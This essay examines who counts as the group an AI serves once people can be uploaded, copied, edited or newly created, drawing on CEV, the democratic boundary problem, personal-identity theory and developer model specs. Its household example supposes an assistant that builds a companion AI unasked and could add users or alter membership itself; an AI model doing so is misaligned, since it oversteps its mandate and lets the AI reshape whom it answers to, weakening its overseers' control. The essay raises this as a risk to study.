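# Who belongs to the group an AI serves when people can be copied, uploaded, modified or created

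## What is a collective principal, and why is its membership unclear?

An artificial intelligence (AI) that acts for people needs some account of whose wishes it should follow. Often it should follow those of a group, such as the staff of a company, a household, the citizens of a country or, in the most ambitious proposals, humanity. Whoever writes the instruction usually names the group with a phrase and assumes that everyone knows whom the phrase covers. That assumption holds for most purposes today, but it would fail if people could run as software, copy themselves, redesign their children or have a machine make new minds to order. Whether the resulting people and minds would all belong to "humanity", or to "the user's family", depends on what makes someone the same person over time, what anyone owes to people who do not exist yet, and how the instruction is worded. The question becomes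 more awkward if the AI itself can copy people or make new minds, since it could then change the group whose wishes it follows.

### Principals, members and beneficiaries

In economics, a principal is someone who delegates work to an agent, who does it on the principal's behalf. Managing Research Library's *agency theory* gives the examples of a client and her lawyer, and of shareholders and a board member. AI developers use "principal" to mean the person or group whose wishes an AI should follow. Anthropic, for example, names as principals for its model Claude the company itself, the businesses that build products on the model, and the end users.

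A collective principal is a principal made up of several people whom a single phrase picks out, such as "the owners" of a block of flats who hire a building manager. The manager takes instructions from the owners, but she must also keep the stairs safe for tenants, children and the postman, who cannot instruct her. These people are beneficiaries, meaning that the agent should take their welfare into account whether or not it follows their wishes. Anthropic makes the same distinction in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), where it asks Claude to be helpful to the people it works with or for "as well as to society", although society at large does not instruct Claude. So an agent can still consider the welfare of people who are left out of a collective principal.

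A membership rule decides who belongs to the group. In a block of flats, the rule might be "anyone who owns a flat". Weight is how much one member's wishes count relative to another's. Some blocks give each flat one vote and others weight votes by floor area, so the same eight households can reach opposite decisions under the two systems.

Membership rules also differ in how they handle the passage of time. A fixed list names the members at one date and never adds to them, as if the deeds gave a say only to the eight original buyers. An open description covers whoever fits it at the time, so each new buyer joins the owners and each seller leaves. After forty years, the fixed list might have the manager taking orders from two elderly original buyers who now live in another town. If each flat carries one vote, the open description lets an owner get six votes by splitting one flat into six.

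The best-known proposal for pointing a very powerful AI at a group is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put forward in 2004. Suppose a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because she would ask for it if she knew what you know. A CEV-based AI would do this on a vast scale. It would work out what people would want if they knew what it knows, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves better, and it would act where most of them would agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, defines these people as the humans who currently exist. CEV's defenders draw the line there mainly for fairness and simplicity. A commenter on the page listed alternatives, including equal weight for every creature whose wishes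 can plausibly be extrapolated, equal weight for every human who has ever lived, weight for the people who would have existed in future generations, and weight according to present influence. Most of these change who belongs to the group, though weighting by influence can keep the same members and still let a few of them determine the outcome.

### Why the group cannot settle its own membership

Seth Baum (2020) argued in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that programmers cannot easily avoid imposing their own values on everyone else, though CEV appeals partly because it seems to let them. He argued that society has many aggregate views, depending on how individual views are combined, so there is no single one for an AI to discover. Any AI that follows a group therefore rests on three design decisions.

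Baum uses "standing" for the decision about whose values to include. He adapts the word from law, where a person with standing may take part in a case. A self-driving car that learns its style from its occupants gives standing to them but not to the people who live with its pollution. The second decision is measurement, or how to find out what each member wants. In Baum's example of an environmentalist who drives fast, an AI that watches her will drive fast too, while one that asks her how she ought to drive will save energy. Either result could be taken as her real view. The third decision is aggregation, or how to combine what the AI has measured. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from anyone, however often they talked to it, so a persistent minority taught it to say obscenities that many other people did not want.

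These decisions interact. Suppose a mother, a father and a daughter are choosing a holiday. The mother ranks the coast first, then the mountains, then the city. The father prefers the mountains, then the city, then the coast, and the daughter prefers the city, then the coast, then the mountains. By two votes to one, the family prefers the coast to the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the coast. Social choice theorists call this cycle Condorcet's paradox, and majority voting can't resolve it. If two cousins who share the daughter's preferences also get a vote, the city beats the coast by four votes to one and the mountains by three to two. Counting the cousins settles the choice, even though nobody has changed their mind and the voting rule is the same.

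The family could then vote on whether the cousins belong. If everyone votes according to the holiday they want, and both parents would rather leave the destination undecided than go to the city, the three original members reject the cousins by two to one. If the cousins also vote, the group of five accepts them by three to two. Each group votes for its own membership, so another vote can't settle the question unless someone first decides who can vote.

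This is why Baum says that designers cannot simply "let the AI figure it out". A process for finding out what a group wants can address who has standing, but how it does so depends on who had standing at the start. His example is that women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. The example supports a slightly narrower conclusion than he draws, because the all-male electorate did enlarge itself, and an AI that follows a group might let the group do the same. Designers must still choose the starting membership and the procedure for changing it themselves. In 2024, Baum returned to the possibility that people might deliberately manipulate such choices.

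### The boundary problem

Political philosophers encountered this circular problem before AI researchers did. They call it the boundary problem, or the problem of constituting the demos (the people entitled to govern themselves). In a pioneering 1983 article, Frederick Whelan concluded that democracy cannot settle the "logically prior matter of the constitution of the group". Before the people affected by a decision can vote on it, someone must decide who they are. If that also requires a democratic vote, someone must first decide who can vote on that, and so on without end.

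The problem also arises where no border is disputed. When Stockholm held a local referendum on congestion charges, only city residents could vote, and many people thought that commuters from the suburbs should have had a say too (Arrhenius, *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*). The problem can arise for families as well, since Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, counts any social union, from the family up to the world community, as something its members could run democratically.

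Two answers dominate the research introduced in Bowman's *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem* (2022). Under the all-affected principle, all and only the people whom a decision relevantly affects should have a say in it. Under the all-subjected principle, all and only those who are subject to the decision, as citizens are to a law, should have a say. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* also describes an affinity principle, which has fewer supporters and favours people who share national, social or cultural ties. This principle is probably the closest of the three to how people ordinarily talk about a household, since neighbours who suffer from a family's overgrown hedge don't count as members of the family.

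Arrhenius thinks the all-affected principle can stop Whelan's regress. Whom a decision affects depends on people's interests and the decision's consequences, so theory and evidence can answer the question without an earlier vote. In a note he adds that the regress has an obvious end, "when everybody is included". That is a fair reply when the dispute is over which existing humans to count, but it helps much less with copies and newly made minds, because one has to decide whether a copy is somebody in its own right before "everybody" can include it.

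*The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos* (Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson, 2021) offers a different way out of the regress, and argues that writers on the subject have conflated several problems. The regress arises only if a decision cannot be democratic unless the people also democratically chose the rules for making it, the rules for choosing those rules, and so on. The paper rejects this condition. Suppose a monarch, just before an unavoidable abdication, lays down fair voting rules that nobody voted for, and the people then deliberate freely and reach a unanimous decision. It would be odd to call that decision undemocratic because of where the rules came from. This seems right, and it somewhat weakens Baum's argument, because a group's decisions can still be democratic even if a designer drew the group's first boundary.

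The boundary still needs a justification, and Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson treat it as a separate question whether the concept of democracy, or the values that make democracy worth having, can supply one. Robert Goodin, whom they quote, pointed out that if a theory of democracy has no rule for composing the demos, then no way of composing it could violate democratic principles. In the volume that Bowman edited, Goodin finds it unsatisfactory to say that no principled grounds exist, since that would undermine the legitimacy of whatever the group enacted. The problem would be worse with an AI that could change the membership of its own principal, because without such grounds any group it produced would be as proper as any other.

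### Why the edge seldom matters today

Disputes over who belongs to a people nearly always concern how to classify humans who already exist. The human population changes slowly, and no one controls it closely. If a political party's members had more children in order to win American elections, they would wait eighteen years for the first child to vote, and the children might then support the other side. People also change only within limits. Someone's body, memories, parentage and legal name normally stay together for life, so membership rules based on any one of them pick out the same person. And each person exists only once, so officials can enforce "one person, one vote" by crossing names off a register.

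Present decisions affect who will exist. Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle* quotes Derek Parfit, who observed that a choice between two economic policies changes who marries whom and when they conceive. After three centuries, Parfit thought, a community might contain nobody who would also have been born under the other policy. But the effect takes a long time, and no government could use it to select the citizens it wanted.

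Several technologies would loosen these constraints. Brain emulation, or uploading, would reproduce the workings of a particular person's brain in a computer process, separating the person's memories and character from their body. An emulation would also be software, which is easy to duplicate. Baum points out that AIs, which can also be copied, could outweigh the human population if they were given standing and each copy had an equal say. Genetic editing and other enhancements could produce descendants who differ from present humans far more than children now differ from their parents. Baum discusses such "posthumans" and notes that they might never exist unless a powerful AI gives them standing in advance, because the humans alive beforehand might prefer that they did not. Finally, engineers might build AIs that have wishes and interests of their own. In Bowman's volume, Ludvig Beckman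 and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg conclude that neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle excludes AIs as such. They would require an AI to meet a standard of agency and to be the sort of thing that can have a claim on others, and they are unsure whether any AI ever will.

### A family and its assistant

The difficulty is easier to see in a household than in humanity as a whole. Imagine a mother, a father, their daughter and the father's father, who live together and share an AI assistant. It manages their money, their calendar and most of the machines in the house, and they have told it to follow "the family's wishes" without defining the phrase.

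In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, Miller objects that most writers ask only who is entitled to join the deciding body, and neglect which issues it may decide and to whom its decisions apply. For example, the family members who choose a holiday may not be the same ones who decide whether to sell the grandfather's old house. On an ordinary day, the assistant can still count four family members and do its work, but five events would make the counting harder.

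1. A birth. The parents have a son. For some years he will have no opinion on most of what the assistant does, and everyone in the house regards him as family from the first day.

2. The grandfather's upload. The grandfather dies, and a company starts an emulation of his brain from a scan that it took shortly before his death. The emulation remembers the household and asks the assistant to leave his room as it was.

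3. Ten thousand copies of one member. The daughter, grown up by now and living as an emulation herself, starts ten thousand copies, which are further running instances that all begin from the same state. She and the copies together form a lineage. At the outset they agree about nearly everything, and all of them call the parents Mum and Dad.

4. A genetically edited child. The parents have another daughter, after a clinic has edited the embryo's genome so heavily that her abilities and temperament fall well outside the range of her relatives'.

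5. A companion AI. The mother is lonely, and the assistant builds a second AI to keep her company. The companion talks about what it would like for the household, and after a few months she begins to speak of it as one of the family. Nobody had asked the assistant to make it.

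## Whom do existing proposals for AI count?

Unlike most instructions that mention humanity, CEV has an explicit membership rule. It includes only the humans alive when the AI starts work. If the family applied this rule on the day it got its assistant, the group would be the mother, father, daughter and grandfather. The son, the edited child, the companion AI and the daughter's ten thousand copies would get a say only if those four, thinking clearly and knowing the facts, would want them to have one.

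### Why CEV starts with the living

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) treated living people as a starting point. He called CEV an "initial dynamic", a first procedure used mainly to work out what procedure people would want in its place. The programmers would begin with "humanity's billions as they exist today", and the majority could then choose to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round. He preferred a collective start because a group that decides together can later split into individuals who each get their own wishes, whereas individuals who start out separate have no joint procedure for changing the rules between them.

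On Arbital, Yudkowsky later explained why other candidates, such as mammals, do not get a say from the beginning. If people who knew more and had thought for longer would want mammals to have a say, CEV will give them one. If they would not, programmers who had built it in would have made a permanent mistake. Nobody knows what an extrapolated mammal would want, either. In Yudkowsky's example, the animals outvote the humans and choose a world in which they rule over other, suffering animals.

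Yudkowsky saw that the people who build the AI could use these arguments to count only themselves. They could say that their own extrapolated wishes will lead to consulting the rest of humanity if that is right, and that the rest of humanity might turn out to want something horrible. So he relied on a further argument, that "everyone alive" is a Schelling point, an option people can settle on without negotiating because it is the obvious one. It includes everyone who could support the project, permit it or get angry about it, and it gives them less reason to fight over who controls the AI. Under this rule, someone who wants animals protected has to use some of their own influence on it, as with anything else they want. They might not need much, because CEV does not simply count how many people hold each wish. In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear wish held by 10 percent of humanity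 might offset a weak and muddled preference held by 60 percent.

Yudkowsky gave much the same answer about intelligent life elsewhere in the universe, which might have wishes as alien as a parasitic wasp's and is not here to withdraw its support. The dead are a harder case because their wishes would be fairly familiar and some of them contributed to the project, including the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote early on about machines more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky replied that the living can vote to include the dead if that seems fair, and that dead people such as the physicist Leo Szilard cannot complain if they are left out.

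Babies will not complain either, but Yudkowsky counts very young children, along with tribes that have never heard of AI and any cryonics patients (people frozen at death in the hope of revival) who turn out to be retrievable. He thinks that ignoring powerless people who are alive is nastier than ignoring the dead, that these people will be present in the future the AI shapes, and that their relatives might take offence. These are decent reasons, but only the last has much to do with securing cooperation. The boundary of CEV therefore depends partly on who could cause trouble and partly on whom it would be unkind to leave out, and the two tests can give different results for a new kind of mind. The grandfather in the household is an example, because the scan of his brain makes him seem more like a retrievable cryonics patient than like Szilard.

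### What the first members could do to everyone else

A group that can extend its own membership can also shrink it, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2004. He wrote that if 80 percent of people remained selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent. They might also let anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent sentient beings, since the victims would have no vote when the rule passed. He called this a real possibility but declined to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure, because he expected to get some of the rights wrong.

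The Arbital entry has a more elaborate safeguard. The AI first works out what everyone alive would want. It then works out what the project's contributors would want, weighted by how much each contributed, and uses this to accept or reject the first result, but not to amend it. If the result is rejected, the AI tries again with all living humans except those whose extrapolated selves would ignore other people's wishes and welfare if they held unchecked power. It checks the new result against the contributors' extrapolated wishes in the same way, and shuts down if that result is also rejected. This would probably stop the worst outcomes, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has. It also makes membership depend partly on character, since someone could be excluded because of how an idealised version of them would use unchecked power.

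Yudkowsky worried that builders might keep changing the group until they liked the answer, which he compared to gerrymandering. If CEV failed, he thought they might instead extrapolate an idealised generic human or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. He would allow them about three attempts. Picking one of three options gives the builders about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3) of influence over the future, while picking one of sixteen gives them 4 bits.

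The AI might also create new people just by trying to find out what existing people want. To predict what a woman would think after another fifty years of life, it might run a model of her so detailed that the model is itself a person. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to use only models that are not sentient, but he feared that this limit could bias the results and might, for example, prevent the AI from working out what counts as a sentient simulation. A group would need to answer that question before deciding whether to admit emulations.

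### Is "everyone alive" really the obvious line?

A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that any of the rival membership rules it lists is obvious enough to end the argument. If the aim is to prevent conflict, the commenter wrote, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they gain nothing by breaking the agreement. But giving everyone alive equal weight takes a great deal of influence away from nearly every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the project needs.

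The commenter imagined becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and trying not to behave badly. Redistributing all resources equally would draw justified complaints, and so would leaving everything as it is. Rapid growth might satisfy people who only want pleasant lives, since there would be plenty for all. But many people also care about what the rest of the world is like, and they would still compete to shape it.

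This objection is mostly about how much weight each member gets, since investors could accept that every living human belongs to the group and still demand more votes within it. But it does weaken the claim that people would converge on CEV's rule without bargaining. A defender can answer that this rule is much easier to verify than a table of negotiated shares, because outsiders would only need to check that the AI's instructions count each living person once. An agreement that nobody can verify will not reassure anyone. I find that persuasive for the world as it is, but less so once people can run as software, because "everyone alive" is then harder to define. People would have to agree on whether an emulation is alive, and whether two running copies are one person or two, before they could use the rule to avoid bargaining.

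### Counting every sentient being

Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes a much wider group. Under sentientist coherent extrapolated volition (SCEV), an AI would follow what all present and future sentient beings would agree on wanting under ideal conditions. An animal or a digital mind would count if it had a non-negligible chance of being sentient, because Moret thinks it is wrong to risk harming a being just because we are unsure whether it is sentient.

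Moret argues that under CEV, the interests of animals and digital minds count only as far as humans turn out to care about them. The main argument compares this to an AI that extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive of the company that built it, or only the wishes of men. Few people would accept such an AI just because the executive might, after enough reflection, care about everyone else as much as himself, because if he didn't, everyone left out would suffer.

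Moret thinks that their position is worse. People tend to care more about those who resemble them, and factory farming shows how much suffering humans will inflict on other animals for a small benefit. Digital minds would also be easy to copy, and it may be hard to tell whether they are suffering. A civilisation that ignored them could unintentionally cause far more suffering than there has been in Earth's history, perhaps by running huge numbers of detailed simulations. Factory farming is strong evidence of how people act now, but weaker evidence of what they would want after extrapolation, because CEV is meant to correct for ignorance and thoughtlessness. However, no one has shown how much of the indifference would remain after that correction.

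To deal with future beings, Moret prefers a version of SCEV in which the AI consults only the beings that exist when it chooses. After it acts, it adds any beings that have come into existence as a result and consults the enlarged group before acting again. Moret expects the existing members to avoid creating a population that would take over, because they would know that newcomers will have a say. He rejects a version in which the AI chooses whatever would best satisfy all the beings expected to exist after it acts, because the AI could then create vast numbers of digital minds whose easily satisfied wishes would outweigh everyone else's.

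This removes the AI's direct reason to make easily satisfied minds, but members still have a reason to create allies. Suppose 60 percent of the group want to spread wildlife to other planets and 40 percent are against it. The 60 percent could favour creating minds that share their view, and each new mind would strengthen their side from the next round onwards. Whether the opponents could stop them depends on how SCEV weighs a firm objection, which Moret does not specify. His rule also brings victims into the group only once they exist. He relies on their overwhelming wish not to suffer to make the AI intervene then, which should work if the AI can recognise their suffering.

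Yudkowsky's argument about agreement answers the charge that CEV treats animals as worthless. On this view, animals are not in the group because nobody needs their cooperation to build the AI, and their exclusion implies nothing about whether their welfare matters. This is the familiar distinction between members and beneficiaries. A person who cares about pigs brings that concern into the group along with all their others.

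Moret objects that CEV makes an exception for powerless humans but not for animals. If it would be unfair to leave out a severely disabled person who cannot affect the project, he sees no good reason why leaving out a pig would be fair. He adds that a few generations ago, people making this choice would have found it natural to exclude many powerless humans. He also appeals to the all-affected principle, since a superintelligent AI would affect every sentient being. He notes that simplicity cannot determine whom to include, because extrapolating a single person would be simpler still.

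I think Moret is right about the inconsistency. A rule based purely on cooperation would have to exclude infants and admit any new mind powerful enough to cause trouble. It would count ten thousand emulations that controlled the power grid but exclude a lone emulation on a disconnected server. Few people would defend that as a principle, though it may well be an accurate description of how a real agreement would come about.

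Moret is unsure whether anyone should try to build SCEV. Existing decision-makers might prefer CEV, and a campaign for animals could provoke a backlash that left the animals worse off. Small errors could also be more dangerous in an AI that values digital minds, because it might create enormous numbers of them and then fail to notice that they were in pain. He firmly concludes only that if people could implement either proposal successfully, they would have very strong moral reasons to choose SCEV.

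### What AI developers have written

Companies that train AI models have mostly avoided the question of whom to count by assigning roles. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, set out to align them with the needs of "users and developers" while advancing a mission to benefit "all of humanity". Of these groups, only users and developers give the models instructions.

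OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* states more explicitly that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. The models should follow a chain of command, made up of the Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would dislike the result. OpenAI's reason is that if its models chose which instructions to obey according to their own view of what is good for society, the company would be ruling on moral questions for a very large number of people. The preamble still helps to settle ambiguous cases. Who belongs to "humanity" might therefore matter in an unusual case, but it would not affect most of the model's work.

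OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026 and kept this structure. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The Spec also calls for "care", which includes attention to the circumstances of people affected by the model's actions. This report calls those people beneficiaries, whether or not they are users. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

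This is less of a step towards CEV than it might sound, because the revised Spec restricts how far a model may act on its own view of what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged, though he regretted that OpenAI had dropped "love humanity" as a separate section. He also quotes a passage warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone really wants or "what future society should choose". A model may help a user think again before sending an angry email, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. CEV would have an AI act on such predictions for everyone alive. The two positions are compatible, because Yudkowsky meant CEV for a far more capable AI whose builders had good reason to trust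 it, but OpenAI is not asking its present models to find out what humanity wants and do it.

Anthropic's constitution also assigns principals by role, and another AI agent can be a user just as a human can. In the household, the companion AI could therefore become a user of the family's assistant as soon as the mother let it give the assistant instructions, even if no one had decided whether it was family.

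Roles work well for deciding whose messages to obey, but less well when the assistant has to act for a group whose members disagree. Ten thousand copies of the daughter might share one account or open ten thousand, and the role of user doesn't determine how many votes they should get. A role also protects the group only while someone other than the AI controls who gets it. An assistant that managed the household's accounts could add users itself.

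Some American states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. Utah's 2024 law bars governmental bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI and many other non-human things. Legal personhood allows a human or a company to own property and to sue, so the companion AI could not own the family's house in either state. The parents could still tell their assistant to treat it as one of the family, because these laws do not govern whose wishes a private machine follows. If the grandfather's emulation sued in Idaho to get its house back, the court would first have to decide whether to treat it as an artificial intelligence or as the grandfather himself.

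## Does an uploaded or modified person still belong to the group?

The grandfather's relatives could give the Idaho court three separate reasons to treat his emulation as one of the household: that he is still the same person (identity), that he is a human being (kind), or that he is family (relationship). An ordinary grandfather meets all three criteria, so hardly anyone needs to ask which one an instruction relies on. An upload, a heavily edited child or a companion AI might meet one but not another.

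### Emulating a person and imitating one

The court should first check whether the program is an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces the same outputs as a brain by reproducing the brain's internal causal workings at some chosen level of biological detail. A simulation only has to match the outputs. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can copy the author's style and opinions convincingly, but a diary contains far too little information to reconstruct the author's brain. If someone asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model will probably invent a memory, whereas an emulation would either recall the event or report that it couldn't.

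A chatbot trained on the grandfather's letters and voice messages therefore predicts what he would say, however much it sounds like him. If the assistant asks it whether to sell his old house, the answer is evidence of what he wanted, much like the opinion of a friend who knew him well, but it isn't an instruction from him. The family could catch a crude imitation by asking about something that only his sister remembers. More letters and recordings would make an imitation harder to catch, but they wouldn't turn it into an emulation.

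Families are likely to face this problem long before they face a real upload. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once while picking out individual cells and their signals. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show the connections between neurons is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Researchers had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

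Work on flies is much further along. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, showed a simulated fly that walks and grooms itself under the control of a software replica of 139,255 neurons. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) explains that the fly cannot form memories because the model has no rules for changing its connections with experience. For that reason alone, it falls short of what Zanichelli and colleagues call a minimal brain emulation, which must be able to grow and prune connections. An uploaded grandfather with the same limitation might recognise everyone in the house but form no new memories, even of being told that he had died.

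The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) reports scientists' estimates that full emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish are three to eight years away, and that a human emulation is a few decades away. AI could shorten this by speeding up neuroscience, which is the main reason Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* gives for thinking uploads might arrive within decades. Stanford researchers plan to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on five years of new data, though The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts that this is feasible or useful. Even if it works, the twin might only simulate the brain, since a model can learn to predict a brain's activity without producing it the same way.

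### Is the emulation still Grandfather?

Even if the company's emulation is faithful, whether it is the grandfather depends on what it takes for a person to continue existing. Philosophers give two main answers.

Animalists hold that each of us is a biological organism, and usually that we last as long as the organism does, whatever happens to our minds. Each of us was therefore once an embryo and could survive in a vegetative state. Psychological-continuity theorists hold that you are whoever inherits your mental life in the right way. On the usual definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, a later person is psychologically connected with you if her mental states depend largely on yours through the right sort of cause, as when your experience gives her a memory. She is psychologically continuous with you if a chain of such connections links you. On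 this view, an old woman who has forgotten her student days is still the student, because she remembers working as a lawyer, and the lawyer remembered being a student. Most philosophers writing on the subject since the early twentieth century have accepted some version of the psychological-continuity view.

If the scan destroys the brain, animalists conclude that the grandfather is dead. Olson argues in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism* that a scan can't turn an organism into information and move it to a computer, just as nobody can send a dog by telegraph. On his view, a material thing can replace all its parts over the years but not all at once. Psychological-continuity theorists can conclude that the emulation is the grandfather, though some deny that copying a brain's contents preserves psychological continuity in the right way.

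In a further objection from Olson, two Wittgenstein societies own the same scan of the philosopher's brain. The British society wants only a replica, because it plans to question it at length and feels that Wittgenstein himself has suffered enough. The Austrian society wants the man himself, to attract tourists. Yet both would have to do exactly the same thing with the scan. Likewise, the company would have to do the same thing whether the family asked for Grandfather himself or a copy of him.

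If a scan leaves the brain intact, animalists can easily say that the grandfather is the man who gets up afterwards. Psychological-continuity theorists have a much harder time, because the man and the emulation are both psychologically continuous with the grandfather, and one person can't be two. They usually add a non-branching condition, under which a later person is you only if nobody else at that time is also continuous with you. But then the grandfather would cease to exist as soon as someone ran the emulation, even though the scan did him no harm. Olson points out that, for all he knows, Martians could be copying his brain at this moment, in which case he would cease to exist and nobody would notice. Theorists can reply that a person whose brain survives stays with the brain. Most people would surely agree, but the theorists would then be making physical continuity decisive in this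 case after treating it as unnecessary in the other.

The non-branching condition would also make a poor membership rule. The company scanned the grandfather while he was alive and started the emulation after he died. Under the condition, the emulation can be him only because the company waited. Anyone with the file could also end his membership by starting a second emulation, without touching the first. If a family gave its assistant this rule and access to the file, the assistant could remove him from the group at any time.

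Some defenders of uploading identify a person with a pattern of information. Two running emulations of a grandfather could then be the same person, just as two copies of *Moby-Dick* are the same book. Olson replies that a pattern can't change, whereas people do, for example when they fall asleep and wake up. The two emulations would also diverge as they ran, like two copies of *Moby-Dick* that gained different chapters and so were no longer the same book. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that people who rely on this view must explain why anyone should want to survive in such a form.

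Gradual replacement avoids much of this trouble. In Olson's version, surgeons scan a small part of the brain, let a computer take over its work by radio, destroy the part and move on to the next, until all the thinking happens in the computer. The process need never produce two complete minds, so psychological-continuity theorists can say that the grandfather survives. Animalists would say that he is the body on the operating table, which no longer has a brain. But if the surgeons put the artificial parts inside his skull, animalists could accept that he survives, as he would with an artificial hip. He would cease to exist only after they had replaced most of the rest of his body too. Francescotti (2021) finds it tempting to think that people could survive even that if it happened slowly enough, which seems to conflict with animalism, since an animal has to be largely organic.

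### When more facts do not help

Parfit's 1971 article *Personal Identity* gives a reason to doubt that better science will settle whether the emulation is the grandfather. Parfit imagined that surgeons divide his brain and put each half into a new body. People have survived the loss of half their brain, so we can suppose that each half is enough to preserve his character and memories. Two people wake up, and both remember being Parfit.

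He would have survived if only one transplant had worked, so it seems absurd that he would die because both did. He can't be just one of the two resulting people, because neither has a better claim to be him. It is also hard to say that he is both, since they could live far apart and not recognise each other if they met. The philosopher David Lewis suggested that there were two people all along, sharing one body until the operation separated them. His view is consistent, but it would mean that the number of people in the household today depends on what somebody does with a scan in ten years.

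Parfit's story gives us all the relevant details, including where each half of the brain went and what each person remembers, but we still can't say which of them, if either, is Parfit. He thought there might be no answer, just as there may be no answer to whether England was the same nation after 1066. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) calls such questions empty because the rival answers describe the same facts in different words. Parfit compared people to clubs. If a club closes and some of its members start one with the same name and rules years later, there may be no further fact about whether it is the same club. But if the original club had a rule about how to restart it, that rule would settle the question.

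The family could do the same by deciding in advance who counts as "Grandfather" if he is ever scanned. Otherwise the assistant will have to choose one of the people it obeys, because even knowing everything about his brain won't settle the question.

Parfit thought people need not be troubled by the missing answer. One of his cases is close to the grandfather's. A man on Earth learns that a scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days, while a replica on Mars will love his wife, look after his children and finish his book. Parfit argued that this is about as good as ordinary survival, even if the replica is someone else, because what matters in survival is psychological continuity. That might well comfort a dying man, but it does less to settle membership. Two successors can both have everything that mattered to him in survival, but they can't both inherit his single vote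 unless someone decides how to divide it.

### Human beings and family members

The emulation could be Grandfather without being human. If he is a mind that has moved to a computer, he has survived but is no longer a living organism of the species *Homo sapiens*. An instruction to serve humanity might then exclude someone it used to include.

Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, examines who "we" are when people warn that AI might destroy us. If we are animals, no silicon machine can be one of us. If we are minds and minds like ours need living tissue, a silicon machine is still excluded, though a machine with the right biological parts might not be. But if we are minds and a mind is defined by how it works rather than what it is made of, an AI with the right kind of consciousness and mental continuity could count as one of us. On this last theory,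 which is a respectable one, humanity would not necessarily end if such AIs outlived every biological human, and an AI told to preserve humanity could obey that instruction even if no biological humans were left.

Sauchelli doubts that any current AI qualifies, because he isn't yet convinced that digital systems can have the relevant kind of consciousness. Even if people are minds, it doesn't follow that every similar mind is one of us, just as a badger wouldn't be one of us merely because people are animals. Something has to connect the newcomer to the group. For future species, Sauchelli considers descent from *Homo sapiens*, perhaps together with an ability to appreciate and continue human culture. The grandfather's emulation has a strong connection of this sort because its mind came from a particular man, while an AI that learned from human writing has a weaker one.

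Family membership usually depends on relationships. Parents who adopt a boy make him family without needing a theory of personal identity. The edited daughter belongs for the same kind of reason, regardless of her genome. The companion AI is not human, nor is it an upload or copy of anyone in the house, but it could become family if the others accept it. A second emulation of the grandfather, running in a laboratory the family has never contacted, has as good a claim to be Grandfather as the one at home, but it has no relationship with anyone in the family.

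The wording of an instruction therefore decides which test matters. "Humanity" mostly relies on kind and "the user's family" on relationship, while a fixed list of names relies on identity. A designer might choose a list to avoid arguments about what counts as human or as family, but applying the list would then depend on theories of identity that disagree about the grandfather. A relationship can also grow out of affection that somebody deliberately encouraged, which weakens it as a test. For example, the mother became fond of the companion after the assistant built it.

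### Why equal status does not bring an equal say

Someone might reply that none of these tests should matter, because it is unfair to treat a mind differently for running on a computer. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively propose two such principles about moral status, which a being has if it or its interests matter for its own sake. Under substrate non-discrimination, two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they run on. Under ontogeny non-discrimination, the same holds if they differ only in how they came into existence.

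The principles apply to the emulation only if it has the same experience as a living man. Cold Takes gives an argument that it would. If surgeons replaced a man's neurons one at a time with electronic ones that sent the same signals, his behaviour would never change, so he could never remark that his thoughts were growing dimmer. This makes it hard to see when his consciousness could fade, but the argument isn't conclusive, since he might lose some of his experience without being able to notice. It also doesn't settle whether he would be the same person at the end.

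Bostrom and Shulman mention two possible exceptions. Some philosophers think relationships can raise a being's moral status, so that a pet or a baby matters more than its mental capacities alone would justify. Others think moral status also depends on what a being could easily have been. Shelly Kagan holds that a severely cognitively disabled human has higher status than an animal with similar abilities, because a very similar process would have produced someone with typical human abilities. On that view, an emulation that came out badly damaged might have higher status than an AI with similarly limited abilities.

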